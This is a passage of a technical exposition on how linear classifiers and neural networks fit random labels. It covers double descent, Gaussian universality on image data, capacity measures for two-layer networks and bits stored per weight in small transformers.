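On new examples with random labels, the classification error is ½ at every α. The test square loss varies with α because it also depends on the size of the scores. The score z of a new example has mean zero and variance q and is independent of the label y, so the average of ½(y − z)² is ½(1 + q).

Above α = 1 we already have q = 1/(α − 1). Below it, infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, so q depends on which one training finds. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty goes to zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent also finds this solution if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights never gain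 a component that has no effect on the training scores.

For this solution and isotropic inputs (equal variance in every direction), their formulas give q = α/(1 − α) below α = 1:

| α | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | ∞ | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Test square loss | 0.56 | 1 | 5 | ∞ | 5.5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Test classification error | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

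The test loss is the same at α and 1/α. On finite data with n = p, the peak is very high but finite, and q is typically of the same order as p. The values for α > 1 hold for any full-rank covariance, but those for α < 1 require isotropic inputs, because the shortest solution relies more on the axes along which the inputs vary most.

Advani and Saxe trace the peak to directions in which the training inputs barely vary. The variation along each principal axis of the training set can be measured by e, the sum of the squares of the inputs' coordinates along that axis, divided by p. For a large isotropic cloud, the non-zero values of e lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². The lower limit is 1 at α = 4, about 0.17 at α = 2, 0.002 at α = 1.1 and zero at α = 1. To fit the random labels along an axis with a small e, least squares needs a large weight, whose square is proportional to 1/e. A new input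 varies as much along that axis as along any other, so the large weight produces a large, meaningless score. Below α = 1, the non-zero values move away from zero again. Some axes then have e = 0, but they do not add to the error, because weights along them that start at zero stay at zero.

Hastie and colleagues give a more intuitive reason for the fall on that side. As p grows with n fixed, the solution can spread the same fit over more coordinates, so its total squared weight goes down.

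This is double descent without the first descent, because random labels contain nothing to learn that could produce it. If we fix n and increase p, the test loss starts near 0.5, rises to a peak at p = n and then falls back towards 0.5. It never drops below 0.5, so a classifier that gave every input a score of zero would always do better. Fitting noise is therefore enough to produce the peak, even when there is no rule for the model to learn.

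The peak in the test loss requires an exact or nearly exact fit. At α = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.1 reduces the test loss from infinity to 1.07, and λ = 1 reduces it to 0.59. For the hinge loss, the weights become infinitely long at α = 2 instead, so its test loss peaks there too.

Stopping gradient descent early works much like a penalty, because training is slowest along the axes with small e. In one of Advani and Saxe's examples, where the variance of the signal was five times that of the noise, stopping at the best time gave a test error within about 3% of that from the best ridge penalty. Their estimate of the best stopping time approaches zero as the signal strength does, so on purely random labels it is best not to train at all.

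Small values of e also slow memorisation. The time gradient descent takes to reach the lowest training loss is proportional to 1/e for the smallest non-zero e, so it is about 70 times longer at α = 1.1 than at α = 2. Label noise matters much less. Below α = 1, the time to reach a given small training error grows only logarithmically with the variance of the noise. Advani and Saxe suggest that this may be why Zhang and colleagues' networks needed only slightly longer to fit random labels than true ones, although their calculation is for a linear network and those networks were nonlinear.

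## Why real images give the same curve as a single Gaussian, and when they do not

Photographs form clumps rather than a single Gaussian cloud, because pictures of trucks, for example, resemble one another more than they resemble pictures of cats. Yet Gerace and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on randomly labelled images have almost exactly the same training loss, at every α, as classifiers trained on one Gaussian cloud. They proved that under certain conditions random labels make the clumps irrelevant, and they concluded that Gaussian inputs are "an excellent model of reality" for this problem. The theorems are sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because for the square loss much of the agreement would occur with almost any inputs.

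### How many clouds become one

The argument replaces the images with a Gaussian mixture of K clouds, where K stays fixed as n and p grow. A mixture with enough clouds can approximate any distribution, but the number needed might be enormous. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) gives a better reason to accept the replacement. It shows that, for linear classifiers, images from a generative adversarial network (a neural network trained to produce realistic images) behave like a Gaussian mixture. The proof assumes that a classifier's scores within each class are close to Gaussian. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that one cannot verify this assumption from the distribution of the data.

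Gerace and colleagues assume the data come from the mixture and show that the centres of its clouds do not affect the training loss, provided the loss function is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z, y) = ℓ(−z, −y). The square loss, the hinge loss and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), are all symmetric.

The proof uses the equations of the previous section, with separate values V_c and q_c for each cloud c. Each cloud also has an average score m_c, because the weights may point partly towards its centre. This average can differ from zero only if the pulls on the training examples do not cancel. For a symmetric loss, the pull on an example with label +1 and score ω is opposite to the pull on an example with label −1 and score −ω. If every m_c is zero, the two cases are equally common, so the pulls cancel and the averages stay at zero. The equations have only one solution, so every m_c must be zero.

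The result is plausible because the cloud centres span few dimensions. With 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, 200 from each of ten clouds, the centres span at most ten directions. A perceptron that didn't use those directions would still have 990 left, and its average least-squares loss would rise only from 0.25 to 0.2525. Using them would also help little. Moving the weights towards one centre raises the scores of all 200 points in that cloud by about the same amount, but typically between 93 and 107 of the 200 labels are +1, so the move worsens the fit for almost as many points as it improves.

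Once the centres no longer matter, clouds with the same covariance are indistinguishable, so the mixture has the same training loss as a single cloud centred on zero with that covariance. This holds for every convex symmetric loss and every λ. In their experiments, Gerace and colleagues use the covariance of the whole dataset, which includes the spread of the centres. With ten clouds, this affects at most nine directions, too few to matter when p is large. Without a penalty, the training loss does not depend on the shared covariance either, by the stretching argument of the previous section.

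The last theorem allows the clouds to have different covariances, but only for least squares with a vanishing penalty. Let ρ_c be the share of points in cloud c. For α above 1, the equations imply that

Σ ρ_c V_c/(1 + V_c) = 1/α  and  Σ ρ_c (V_c − q_c)/(1 + V_c)² = 0

The average loss is ½ Σ ρ_c (1 + q_c)/(1 + V_c)². The second identity lets us replace q_c with V_c in this sum, which leaves ½ Σ ρ_c/(1 + V_c). This equals ½(1 − 1/α) by the first identity, so the average loss depends only on α, even when V_c and q_c differ from cloud to cloud.

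### The experiments

Gerace and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Some pixels never vary across these images, which would make the inputs less than full rank, so they transformed the images first. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used random features, which means they multiplied each image by a fixed random matrix and applied a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. For Fashion-MNIST they used the scattering transform, a fixed series of wavelet filters designed to be insensitive to shifts and rotations.

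They then assigned coin-toss labels and trained linear classifiers with the square and hinge losses. In one series, they set λ to 10⁻¹⁵ and compared the results with the curve for a cloud that is equally wide in every direction. In another, they tried several larger values of λ and used each dataset's own covariance to predict the losses. The measured losses matched the predicted curves in both series. Greyscale photographs from tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, gave the same result, which also held for the logistic loss.

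On raw pixels the fit was slightly worse, with "some (very) small deviations", which they attribute to differences in covariance between the kinds of picture. In raw CIFAR-10 images, the correlations between pixels look different for airplanes than for automobiles and trucks. After random features or scattering, the three correlation matrices look much alike. This explanation is reasonable, but they judged the similarity of the matrices and the fit between measured and predicted losses by eye, without quantifying either.

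### What the square loss cannot show

The least-squares theorem applies beyond Gaussian mixtures because, by the projection argument of the previous section, any full-rank inputs give the same average loss. Full-rank data from rainfall records or share prices would have produced the same curve. The square-loss experiments at λ = 10⁻¹⁵ therefore confirm that the transformed images have full rank and that the computation worked, but they provide almost no evidence about whether images resemble a Gaussian cloud.

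With a positive λ, the square loss depends on a little more. Take the Gram matrix, the n × n table of inner products between the inputs, divide it by n, and call its eigenvalues g₁, …, gₙ. Along the i-th eigenvector, ridge regression fits a fraction gᵢ/(gᵢ + λ) of the labels' component and misses the rest. That component has a mean square of 1 when the labels are coin tosses, so

average training loss = (1/2n) Σ (λ/(λ + gᵢ))²

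For the four points of the first section, the eigenvalues are 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0. With λ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.257, slightly more than the 0.25 without a penalty.

At positive λ, then, the square-loss experiments test only whether the images' Gram matrix has the same eigenvalues as that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. Many non-Gaussian inputs pass this test. Mai and Liao trace the relevant condition to Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur. The condition is that, for any fixed matrix M, x·Mx is close to its average for almost every input x. If M is the identity, for example, nearly all inputs must have about the same length.

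The hinge loss is a better test, although not everywhere. Without a penalty it is zero up to α = 2 for any inputs in general position, by Cover's count. Above α = 2, however, its value does depend on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose half the points come from a cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and the other half from a tiny cloud around the same centre. The points in the tiny cloud have scores close to zero for any moderate weights, so they hardly influence the training. At α = 4, the perceptron in effect fits the wide cloud alone, at two examples per dimension. Least squares gets 16% of the wide cloud's labels wrong and half of the tiny cloud's. The hinge loss is close to 0 on the wide cloud, which is right at its threshold, and close to 1 on the tiny one. The fixed-point equations then give these values for large n and p:

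| α = 4, no penalty | One cloud | Wide cloud and tiny cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Average square loss | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Labels wrong after least squares | 28% | 33% |
| Average hinge loss | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The square loss is unchanged by a difference that considerably changes the other two measures, so the real evidence for universality comes from the hinge-loss experiments. In those, the transformed images matched the single-Gaussian curve at every λ that Gerace and colleagues tried. But even this extreme mixture changes the hinge loss by less than a fifth, so the effect of milder departures from a single Gaussian could easily be too small to see on a plot.

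### Clouds with different shapes

Gerace and colleagues constructed a counterexample in 900 dimensions, using two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different covariances. The coordinates are divided into three blocks. One cloud has a variance of 0.98 in the middle block and 0.01 in the outer two, while the other has 0.01 in the middle and 0.495 in the outer two. At positive λ, the training loss for this mixture visibly differs from the loss for a single cloud with the same overall covariance, for both the square and the hinge loss.

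The differences are small, even though the covariances were chosen to make them visible. They nearly disappear when λ is large, presumably because a strong penalty keeps every score near zero, where the loss is about the same for any inputs. For the square loss, they also vanish as λ goes to zero, as they must. The counterexample shows that the assumption of equal covariances is necessary for an exact theorem, but also that violating it may make little difference in practice.

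In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) gave every point its own variance, drawn at random. For some distributions of the variance, the cloud of points has tails so heavy that its covariance is infinite, so no Gaussian cloud can match it. With random labels, the unpenalised square loss still followed ½(1 − 1/α), in both their calculation and their simulations, but the share of wrong labels depended on how heavy the tails were.

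The result for the square loss is presented as an extension of Gaussian universality to a much larger family of distributions. It can be read at least as naturally as a warning that the curve is not a sign of Gaussian data, since data without a covariance produce the same curve as a Gaussian cloud.

### Three meanings of universality

Researchers use "Gaussian universality" for several different claims. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three:

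- Performance universality: error rates and similar measures stay the same if Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replace the real ones.
- Score universality: the trained classifier's score on a new input is approximately Gaussian.
- Minimiser universality: the trained weights themselves are approximately Gaussian, as the training set varies.

In one regression example, the inputs have independent coordinates, and the distribution of each coordinate has two peaks. With the square loss, Gaussian inputs predict the test error correctly even though the scores are clearly not Gaussian. The prediction fails when some absolute-value loss is mixed in.

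Gerace and colleagues claim less than performance universality, since their theorems concern only the training loss. The example with the tiny cloud shows that the training loss can agree even when the share of wrong training labels does not.

The main result of Yaakoubi and colleagues offers a simple way to see why random labels hide so much of the inputs' distribution. Let θ̄ be the average of the trained weights over many training sets. For a new input x, they find that

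score of x ≈ x·θ̄ + τg

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and τ is a constant. The first term carries whatever the classifier consistently learns from the data, and the second comes from the accidents of a particular training set. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when x·θ̄ is.

With random labels, θ̄ is zero. With a symmetric loss and a ridge penalty, reversing every label in the training set reverses the sign of the weights. The reversed labelling is exactly as likely as the original, so each weight vector cancels against its negative in the average. The first term was the only place where the shape of the inputs' distribution could enter, and it disappears, leaving only the covariance in the equations for the training loss.

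Yaakoubi and colleagues derive the equations behind this explanation from an unproved extension of a comparison theorem for Gaussian data, and they assume minimiser universality to get the distribution of the score. They also require concentrated inputs and a smooth loss, which excludes the hinge loss. Concentration roughly means that the length of an input, or of any part of it, varies only by a bounded amount however large p becomes.

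The concentration requirement fails in all the counterexamples so far. In the 900-dimensional mixture, the length of a point's middle block depends heavily on which cloud the point came from, and heavy-tailed points differ in their total length. So for random labels, it seems to be enough that the images have similar lengths, overall and within any large group of directions, and they do not have to be Gaussian. Photographs vary in brightness and contrast, which may partly explain why raw pixels deviated slightly.

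### Losses that are not convex

Rademacher complexity depends on the smallest fraction of labels a classifier can get wrong, and the 0/1 loss that counts these errors is not convex. Gerace and colleagues conjecture that universality holds for non-convex losses too. If so, the Rademacher complexity of a perceptron on real images would equal its value on Gaussian inputs, which physicists know how to compute. The proof is incomplete at the step from several Gaussian clouds to one, which relies on replica formulas that mathematicians have proved only for convex losses.

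Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a universality theorem that doesn't require convexity. It shows that the smallest achievable training loss is the same as for Gaussian inputs if the best weights lie in a "domain of Gaussianity", a set of directions along which the scores of new inputs are approximately Gaussian. When the input coordinates are independent, this condition means that no coordinate may have a large weight.

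Universality fails in the following example. Suppose every coordinate of every input is +1 or −1, the weights have length 1, and the loss is zero when the score is exactly +1 or −1 and positive everywhere else. A classifier that puts all its weight on the first coordinate then has zero loss on any number of examples. With Gaussian inputs of the same mean and covariance, no weights achieve zero loss once n/p is large enough. Making the labels random would not restore universality, because this loss ignores them.

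The example means that we can't extend the conjecture to all inputs and all losses, but it does not refute the conjecture itself, which concerns mixtures of a few Gaussian clouds. The theorem of Saeed and Montanari does not settle the case of Rademacher complexity, because it requires a continuous loss and the 0/1 loss is discontinuous. Shmalo's theorem on the Ising perceptron, another non-convex problem, is more encouraging because it gives the same capacity for Gaussian inputs and for inputs with ±1 coordinates.

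### Labels that follow a rule

Most of the published failures of Gaussian universality involve labels that depend on the inputs. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) replaced random labels with labels set by a hidden linear rule, possibly with noise, and drew the inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clouds. If the direction of the rule is unrelated to the centres of the clouds, and the loss and the rule are both symmetric, the centres again have no effect, now on the test error as well as the training error. If the clouds also have equal covariances, a single Gaussian gives the same errors.

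A rule with a randomly chosen direction satisfies this condition. Pesce and colleagues tested such rules on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 after applying random features, and the training losses followed the Gaussian prediction. For least squares without a penalty, that prediction is the curve Advani and Saxe found for a noisy linear rule. This curve also follows from the projection argument, so the agreement is again weak evidence about the data.

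Even a small correlation between the labelling rule and the cluster centres breaks universality. Real class labels are strongly correlated with the centres, since the photographs labelled "truck" largely make up one of the clusters. Gerace and colleagues' result for random labels therefore does not carry over to ordinary classification, and they do not claim that it does.

For class labels, the natural comparison is with a Gaussian mixture that has one cloud per class, but this can fail too. Mai and Liao build each input from p independent factors, a few of which are informative:

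x = Σ (y s_k + e_k) v_k

Here v_k is a fixed direction, e_k is noise with variance 1, and s_k is the signal strength, which is zero for the uninformative factors. The training and test errors provably match those of the Gaussian mixture if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The noise in the other factors can have almost any distribution.

An informative factor with s = √2 and noise of either +1 or −1 has the value 2.41 or 0.41 for one class and −0.41 or −2.41 for the other, so its sign always identifies the class. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the sign would be wrong about 8% of the time. Two datasets with the same class means and covariances can therefore differ in how hard they are to classify.

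Mai and Liao also found that, on their model, least squares gives a classifier with asymptotically the same accuracy on a given test set whether or not the training inputs are Gaussian. In a simulation with 800 examples in 200 dimensions and ±1 noise in an informative factor, logistic regression beat least squares even when each had its best penalty, but it did not do so on the equivalent Gaussian mixture. Their theorem assumes at least one informative factor, and a random-label task has none. The theorem therefore does not formally cover random labels, but it is consistent with the agreement on randomly labelled images.

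Yaakoubi and colleagues show the failure on real data with a classifier trained on raw MNIST pixels to distinguish the digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. The scores were not Gaussian, and Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance gave the wrong error rate. In their formula, the average weights θ̄ are no longer zero, so the classifier consistently projects the images onto a direction in which they are not Gaussian. With random labels, MNIST did follow the Gaussian curve (although through random features), which suggests that the labels matter more than the images.

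Heavy tails and larger training sets cause further failures. According to *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026), matching the mean and variance is enough to predict the test error for inputs with light tails, but not when the variance is infinite. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) finds that the Gaussian replacement for random features can break down even with isotropic Gaussian inputs, once the problem grows beyond the proportional limit. This happens because the labels contain a low-dimensional pattern that a purely Gaussian model does not capture. Random labels have no such pattern, so this failure does not directly apply to them.

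### Features that depend on the labels

The theory assumes that the coordinates given to the classifier are fixed before the random labels are drawn. Random features and the scattering transform satisfy this condition. Neural networks in the lazy regime satisfy it approximately, because training changes their inner layers so little that they act as fixed features. Gerace and colleagues extend their conclusions to deep learning only in this regime and leave other multi-layer networks to future work.

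Ordinary training adjusts the inner layers to fit the labels. The last layer is still a linear classifier, but its inputs now depend on the random labels, so even the projection argument fails. The network can turn the subspace of possible scores towards the particular labels it has to fit, and can therefore fit many more random labels than its last layer could with fixed features. The alignment with the input covariance that Maennel and colleagues proved applies only to the first layer and does not give the error curve for networks trained this way.

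Trained features can also detect non-Gaussian structure that fixed ones miss. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to distinguish two classes of input. One class was Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. The other had the same mean and covariance but was not Gaussian along one hidden direction. The networks succeeded when the number of examples grew as the square of the input dimension. With the same amount of data, classifiers on random features did no better than guessing.

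They also cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which Maria Refinetti and colleagues removed all structure beyond the mean and covariance from each class of training images. The test accuracy of various deep networks fell by up to 65 percentage points. The labels were informative in both experiments, so neither measures how well a network with trained features fits random labels. Together, the experiments show that Gaussian data with the right covariance can be a good substitute for photographs in one task and a very poor one in another.

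## Which dimension the sample size should be compared with

The theory compares the number of examples, n, with the number of coordinates that a linear classifier sees, p. With a neural network, at least five numbers could play the part of p:

- The raw input dimension d is the number of values in one input, such as the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.
- The rank r is the number of linearly independent directions that the inputs span.
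- The number of features p is the number of coordinates that reach the final linear classifier.
- The intrinsic dimension s is the number of coordinates it takes to locate a point within the set that the data come from. A curve has s = 1, however many dimensions it winds through.
- The number of trained weights W counts everything that training can adjust.

For a perceptron on a full-rank Gaussian cloud, all five dimensions are equal. In other cases, the right choice depends mainly on whether the features are fixed before the labels are drawn. If they are, the sample size should be compared with the rank of the features. If training also adjusts the features, capacity grows roughly in proportion to W.

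### The same images as pixels, as features and through a kernel

Take 10,000 images of 784 pixels each. Suppose that 84 pixels near the edges are black in every image, so the images span only 700 dimensions, and that they are otherwise in general position. A linear classifier can see these images directly, or through random features with or without a nonlinearity. The nonlinearity here is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Least squares can fit coin-toss labels exactly until n exceeds the rank, and a perceptron can usually get every sign right until n is about twice the rank:

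| What the classifier sees | Coordinates | Highest possible rank | Exact fit up to | All signs right up to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 700 | 700 images | 1,400 images |
| 3,000 random features, no nonlinearity | 3,000 | 700 | 700 images | 1,400 images |
| 3,000 random ReLU features | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 images | 6,000 images |
| 10,000 random ReLU features | 10,000 | 10,000 | all 10,000 | all 10,000 |
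| Gaussian kernel | unlimited | n | any number | any number |

Without a nonlinearity, the extra features don't help because they only recombine the same 700 directions. The random matrix used to compute the 3,000 ReLU features has about 2.4 million entries, but training never changes them, so they don't add to the number of labels the classifier can fit.

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the inner product of two inputs' features without computing the features. The classifier's score is Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with one coefficient cᵢ for each training image. Fitting the labels means solving Kc = y, where K is the n × n matrix of kernel values. For a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between two images, K is invertible whenever the images are distinct. Every labelling then has an exact solution, and there is no threshold because each new image adds a coefficient. If the kernel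 is the plain inner product x·x′, K has rank at most 700, so there is a threshold again.

Zhang and colleagues solved this system for the MNIST digits. The table K took 30 GB of memory, and solving the system took less than three minutes on an ordinary workstation. They used true labels, but K doesn't depend on the labels, so random ones would have taken no longer.

A ridge penalty makes the rank a poor guide, because directions in which the data barely vary count towards the rank but contribute little to the fit. The usual replacement is the effective dimension,

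d_eff = Σ gᵢ/(gᵢ + λ)

where the gᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Each term is the fraction that ridge regression fits along one direction, so d_eff approaches the rank as λ goes to zero. Suppose 10,000 images have 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 and 9,900 of 0.000001. Without a penalty, the classifier can fit all 10,000 labels. With λ = 0.0001, its effective dimension is only about 197. For coin-toss labels, the average product of label and score over the training set is d_eff/n, or about 0.02 here, compared with 1 for an exact fit.

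### Data that occupy few dimensions

The number of random labels a perceptron can fit depends on how many directions the inputs span, rather than on their intrinsic dimension. For example, the points (t, t², …, t¹⁰⁰) form a curve, with s = 1, yet any 100 of them with different non-zero t are linearly independent. A perceptron can therefore fit about 200 random labels on this curve, just as it can for a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. Researchers often suppose that photographs lie near a set of low intrinsic dimension, but this would not by itself make random labels harder to fit.

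*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to such sets. It uses both the rank r and the Kruskal rank k, which is the largest number such that every k of the points are linearly independent. If k is at least 1 but smaller than r, the number of labelings that a perceptron can produce lies strictly between L(n, k) and L(n, r). In the earlier four-point example with one duplicated point, k = 1 and r = 2, and the count of six lies between 2 and 8.

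They also consider sparse data, where each input combines only a few elements of a fixed basis, so the points lie in a union of flat subspaces. If all the points lie on the two axes of a plane, with some on each, a perceptron can produce only four labelings, however many points there are. Adding unused dimensions to the space doesn't change the number of labelings.

For general sets, their capacity is twice the smallest span of any component of the data. This figure can be too low for typical sets, because the definition requires almost every set of n points, including sets that come entirely from one component, to allow at least half of all labelings. If the data lie in two orthogonal subspaces of 50 dimensions each, the capacity in this sense is 100. But if half the points fall in each subspace, the perceptron can fit the halves independently, so the typical limit is about 200, twice the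 overall rank. With 90% of the points in one subspace, the limit is about 111.

For ReLU features the discrepancy can be much larger. Within a small enough region, all images activate the same units, so the features are a linear function of the pixels and span at most d dimensions. The strict capacity is therefore at most 2d, no matter how many features there are. In the table above this would be 1,568 images, although the limit for images spread over many regions could reach 6,000. The typical limit is the better guide to a random-label experiment on a varied dataset.

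The same question arises for the scattering transform, which Gerace and colleagues applied to clothing images. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that the capacity is twice the number of output coordinates if no region of inputs with positive volume has all its outputs in a smaller subspace. Whether this condition holds depends mainly on how the filters and the nonlinearity work together. Pooling, which merges neighbouring outputs, generally lowers the capacity. For a high capacity, the paper recommends non-polynomial nonlinearities and a design that fills all the output dimensions within the first few layers.

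### One label for a whole group of points

Sometimes the labels are random but not independent, because a whole group of points shares one. Chou and colleagues study groups such as a network's internal responses to all the pictures in one class. A perceptron has to put each group entirely on one side of its hyperplane. The capacity is the number of groups divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which it can typically still do so. It is approximately

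(1 + 1/R²)/D

where D is the effective number of directions in which a group varies, and R is the group's size relative to its distance from the origin. In a layer with 512 units, groups with D = 10 and R = 1 have a capacity of 0.2, so the layer can separate about 102 of them. Halving R raises this to 256. For very large groups the capacity falls to 1/D, since the hyperplane has to run parallel to nearly all D directions of every group, and each group then uses up D dimensions. The approximation breaks down for tiny groups, where it exceeds 2, the capacity for single points.

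The sample size is the number of independent labels, so 100 groups of 500 images, with one label per group, count as 100 samples, not 50,000. The layer's width doesn't determine the result. When Chou and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10, the capacity of its last layer rose more when training changed the network's features more.

### A network that can fit any labels

Once training can adjust the features, we can ask how many weights guarantee a perfect fit. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can give any n distinct points in d dimensions any labels at all:

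1. Choose a direction a along which all the points have different positions. Such a direction exists because the points are distinct. Number the points in order, so that their positions are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Choose thresholds that alternate with the positions: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ.
3. Let the network's output for a point z be Σ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0). Hidden unit j is then zero for every point before the j-th and positive for the j-th and all later ones.
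4. Only unit 1 is active for the first point, so choose w₁ to give that point its label. Units 1 and 2 are active for the second point, and w₁ already has its value, so choose w₂ to correct the output. Continue to the last point.

The direction a has d weights, and there are n thresholds and n output weights, which makes 2n + d.

For example, no line through the origin can fit the labels +1, −1, +1, −1 on the points A = (2, 1), B = (1, 2), C = (−1, 2) and D = (−2, 1). If the direction a is the horizontal axis, the positions in order are −2 (D), −1 (C), 1 (B) and 2 (A), and we can use −3, −1.5, 0 and 1.5 as thresholds. The output at D must be −1, so w₁ = −1. At C, unit 1 contributes −2 and unit 2 contributes 0.5w₂, so w₂ = 6 gives the label +1. The same procedure gives w₃ = −12 and w₄ = 18. The network has ten weights and fits all four labels.

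For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 values each, the network would need 102,352 weights. The smallest network in their experiments had almost 12 times as many. A deep network can also replace the wide one. With k layers, each layer needs a width only of order n/k, and the total number of weights remains of order n + d.

This guarantee covers every labelling, so it doesn't give the typical capacity. In the construction, only the n output weights depend on the labels. If the thresholds can depend on them too, fewer units are enough for coin-toss labels. Such labels change sign about n/2 times along the line, and each straight piece of the network's output can cross zero once. About n/2 units and n + d weights are therefore enough. The proof also doesn't show that gradient descent would find the weights it constructs.

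### Typical capacity of two-layer networks

The simplest two-layer network that physicists have studied is the committee machine, in which K perceptrons see the same input and the majority decides. According to Abbara and colleagues, replica calculations show its capacity, in examples per input dimension, growing as K√(log K), and a general bound limits the growth to order K log K. With input dimension d, the network has Kd trained weights, so its capacity per weight grows only as √(log K). Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 multiplies the capacity per input dimension by about 141, but the capacity per weight by only about 1.4. Most of the apparent gain comes from comparing n with d instead of with the number of weights.

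In a simpler variant, the tree committee machine, each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input. *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* (Monasson and Zecchina, 1995) gives the machine's expected capacity for large K as (16/π)√(log K) per weight.

The slow growth without limit comes from the abrupt jump in the hidden units' output. With a smoother activation function g, the capacity per weight stays finite however wide the network is. For a tree network, the simplest replica estimate is

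2 × (average of g′(u)²) / (variance of g(u))

where u is a standard Gaussian variable. If g(u) = u, this gives 2, as for the perceptron. It gives 2.93 for the ReLU, and for a step function it is infinite because the slope at the jump is infinite.

Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, did the calculation for networks in which every hidden unit sees the whole input. They fixed the output weights and let only the hidden weights vary. The simple estimate assumes that all the solutions form one connected region, and a refined one allows for separate clusters of solutions. They also trained networks with 10,000 weights on random data:

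| Activation | Simple estimate, examples per weight | Refined estimate | Reached by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.50 | 3.81 | about 2.5 |
| Error function (S-shaped) | 7.22 | 4.19 | about 3.8 |
| Square | 4 | 3.38 | not tested |

With the ReLU and the error function, fully connected networks have a higher simple estimate than tree networks because the weights of their hidden units become negatively correlated, so different units specialise in different examples.

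Gradient descent falls well short of the refined estimate for the ReLU. Nishiyama and Ohzeki attribute this to local minima, since their theory predicts that the solutions start to split into separate clusters at only about 0.9 examples per weight. The experiment therefore can't confirm the estimate, although a result above it would have refuted it. The refined estimate is also an approximation. For tree networks, *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (2024) replaces it with a calculation that allows unlimited levels of clusters within clusters. For deeper networks, Nishiyama and Ohzeki cite experiments by Mario Geiger and colleagues in which the capacity did not depend on the number of layers.

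### Bits per weight

Counting examples per weight works for binary labels, but a label with a thousand possible values takes more storage. A label drawn uniformly from k classes carries log₂ k bits, so fitting n of them exactly stores

(n/W) × log₂ k bits per weight.

For a perceptron with binary labels, this measure equals α, so its capacity of 2 is two bits per weight. The small Inception network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 stored 0.1 bits per weight. If its capacity is similar to those of the two-layer networks, the experiment was far below the limit.

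Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit for small GPT-style transformers. They trained them on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured the amount memorised as the number of bits saved when the trained model's probabilities are used to compress the dataset. This amount rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.5 bits per weight on average. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. That is only 0.005 examples per weight, so α is misleading when each example holds many bits.

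Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. Morris and colleagues also found, for both random sequences and real text, that the test loss peaks when the dataset contains about as many bits as the model can store. This resembles the least-squares peak at n = p, except that the matching quantities are bits of data and bits of capacity rather than numbers of examples and coordinates.

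The levelling-off depends on the training method. Least squares with binary labels stores one bit per weight at α = 1. Beyond that point it gets some labels wrong, and listing the errors takes n·H(e) bits, where e is the share of wrong labels and H(e) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. Subtracting these bits leaves about 0.57 bits per weight at α = 4 and 0.46 in the limit of large α. The information stored in the labels shrinks even though the number correct beyond chance still grows.

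Song and Ye followed the method of Morris and colleagues and got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per weight. Their transformers learned random labels for whole sequences instead of predicting every token, and the models were far smaller. The smallest stored about 4,900 bits, compared with more than 300,000 in the other study. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Both figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may miss the best solution.

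A sharper result exists for a single d × d matrix that must match each of p random input vectors with its own target among p random output vectors. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) derived the capacity p log p = d²/2 in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, and Barnfield and colleagues proved it. Each match carries log₂ p bits, so at capacity the matrix stores 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per weight.

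| Model | What it stores | Bits per weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Binary labels | 2 | Proof |
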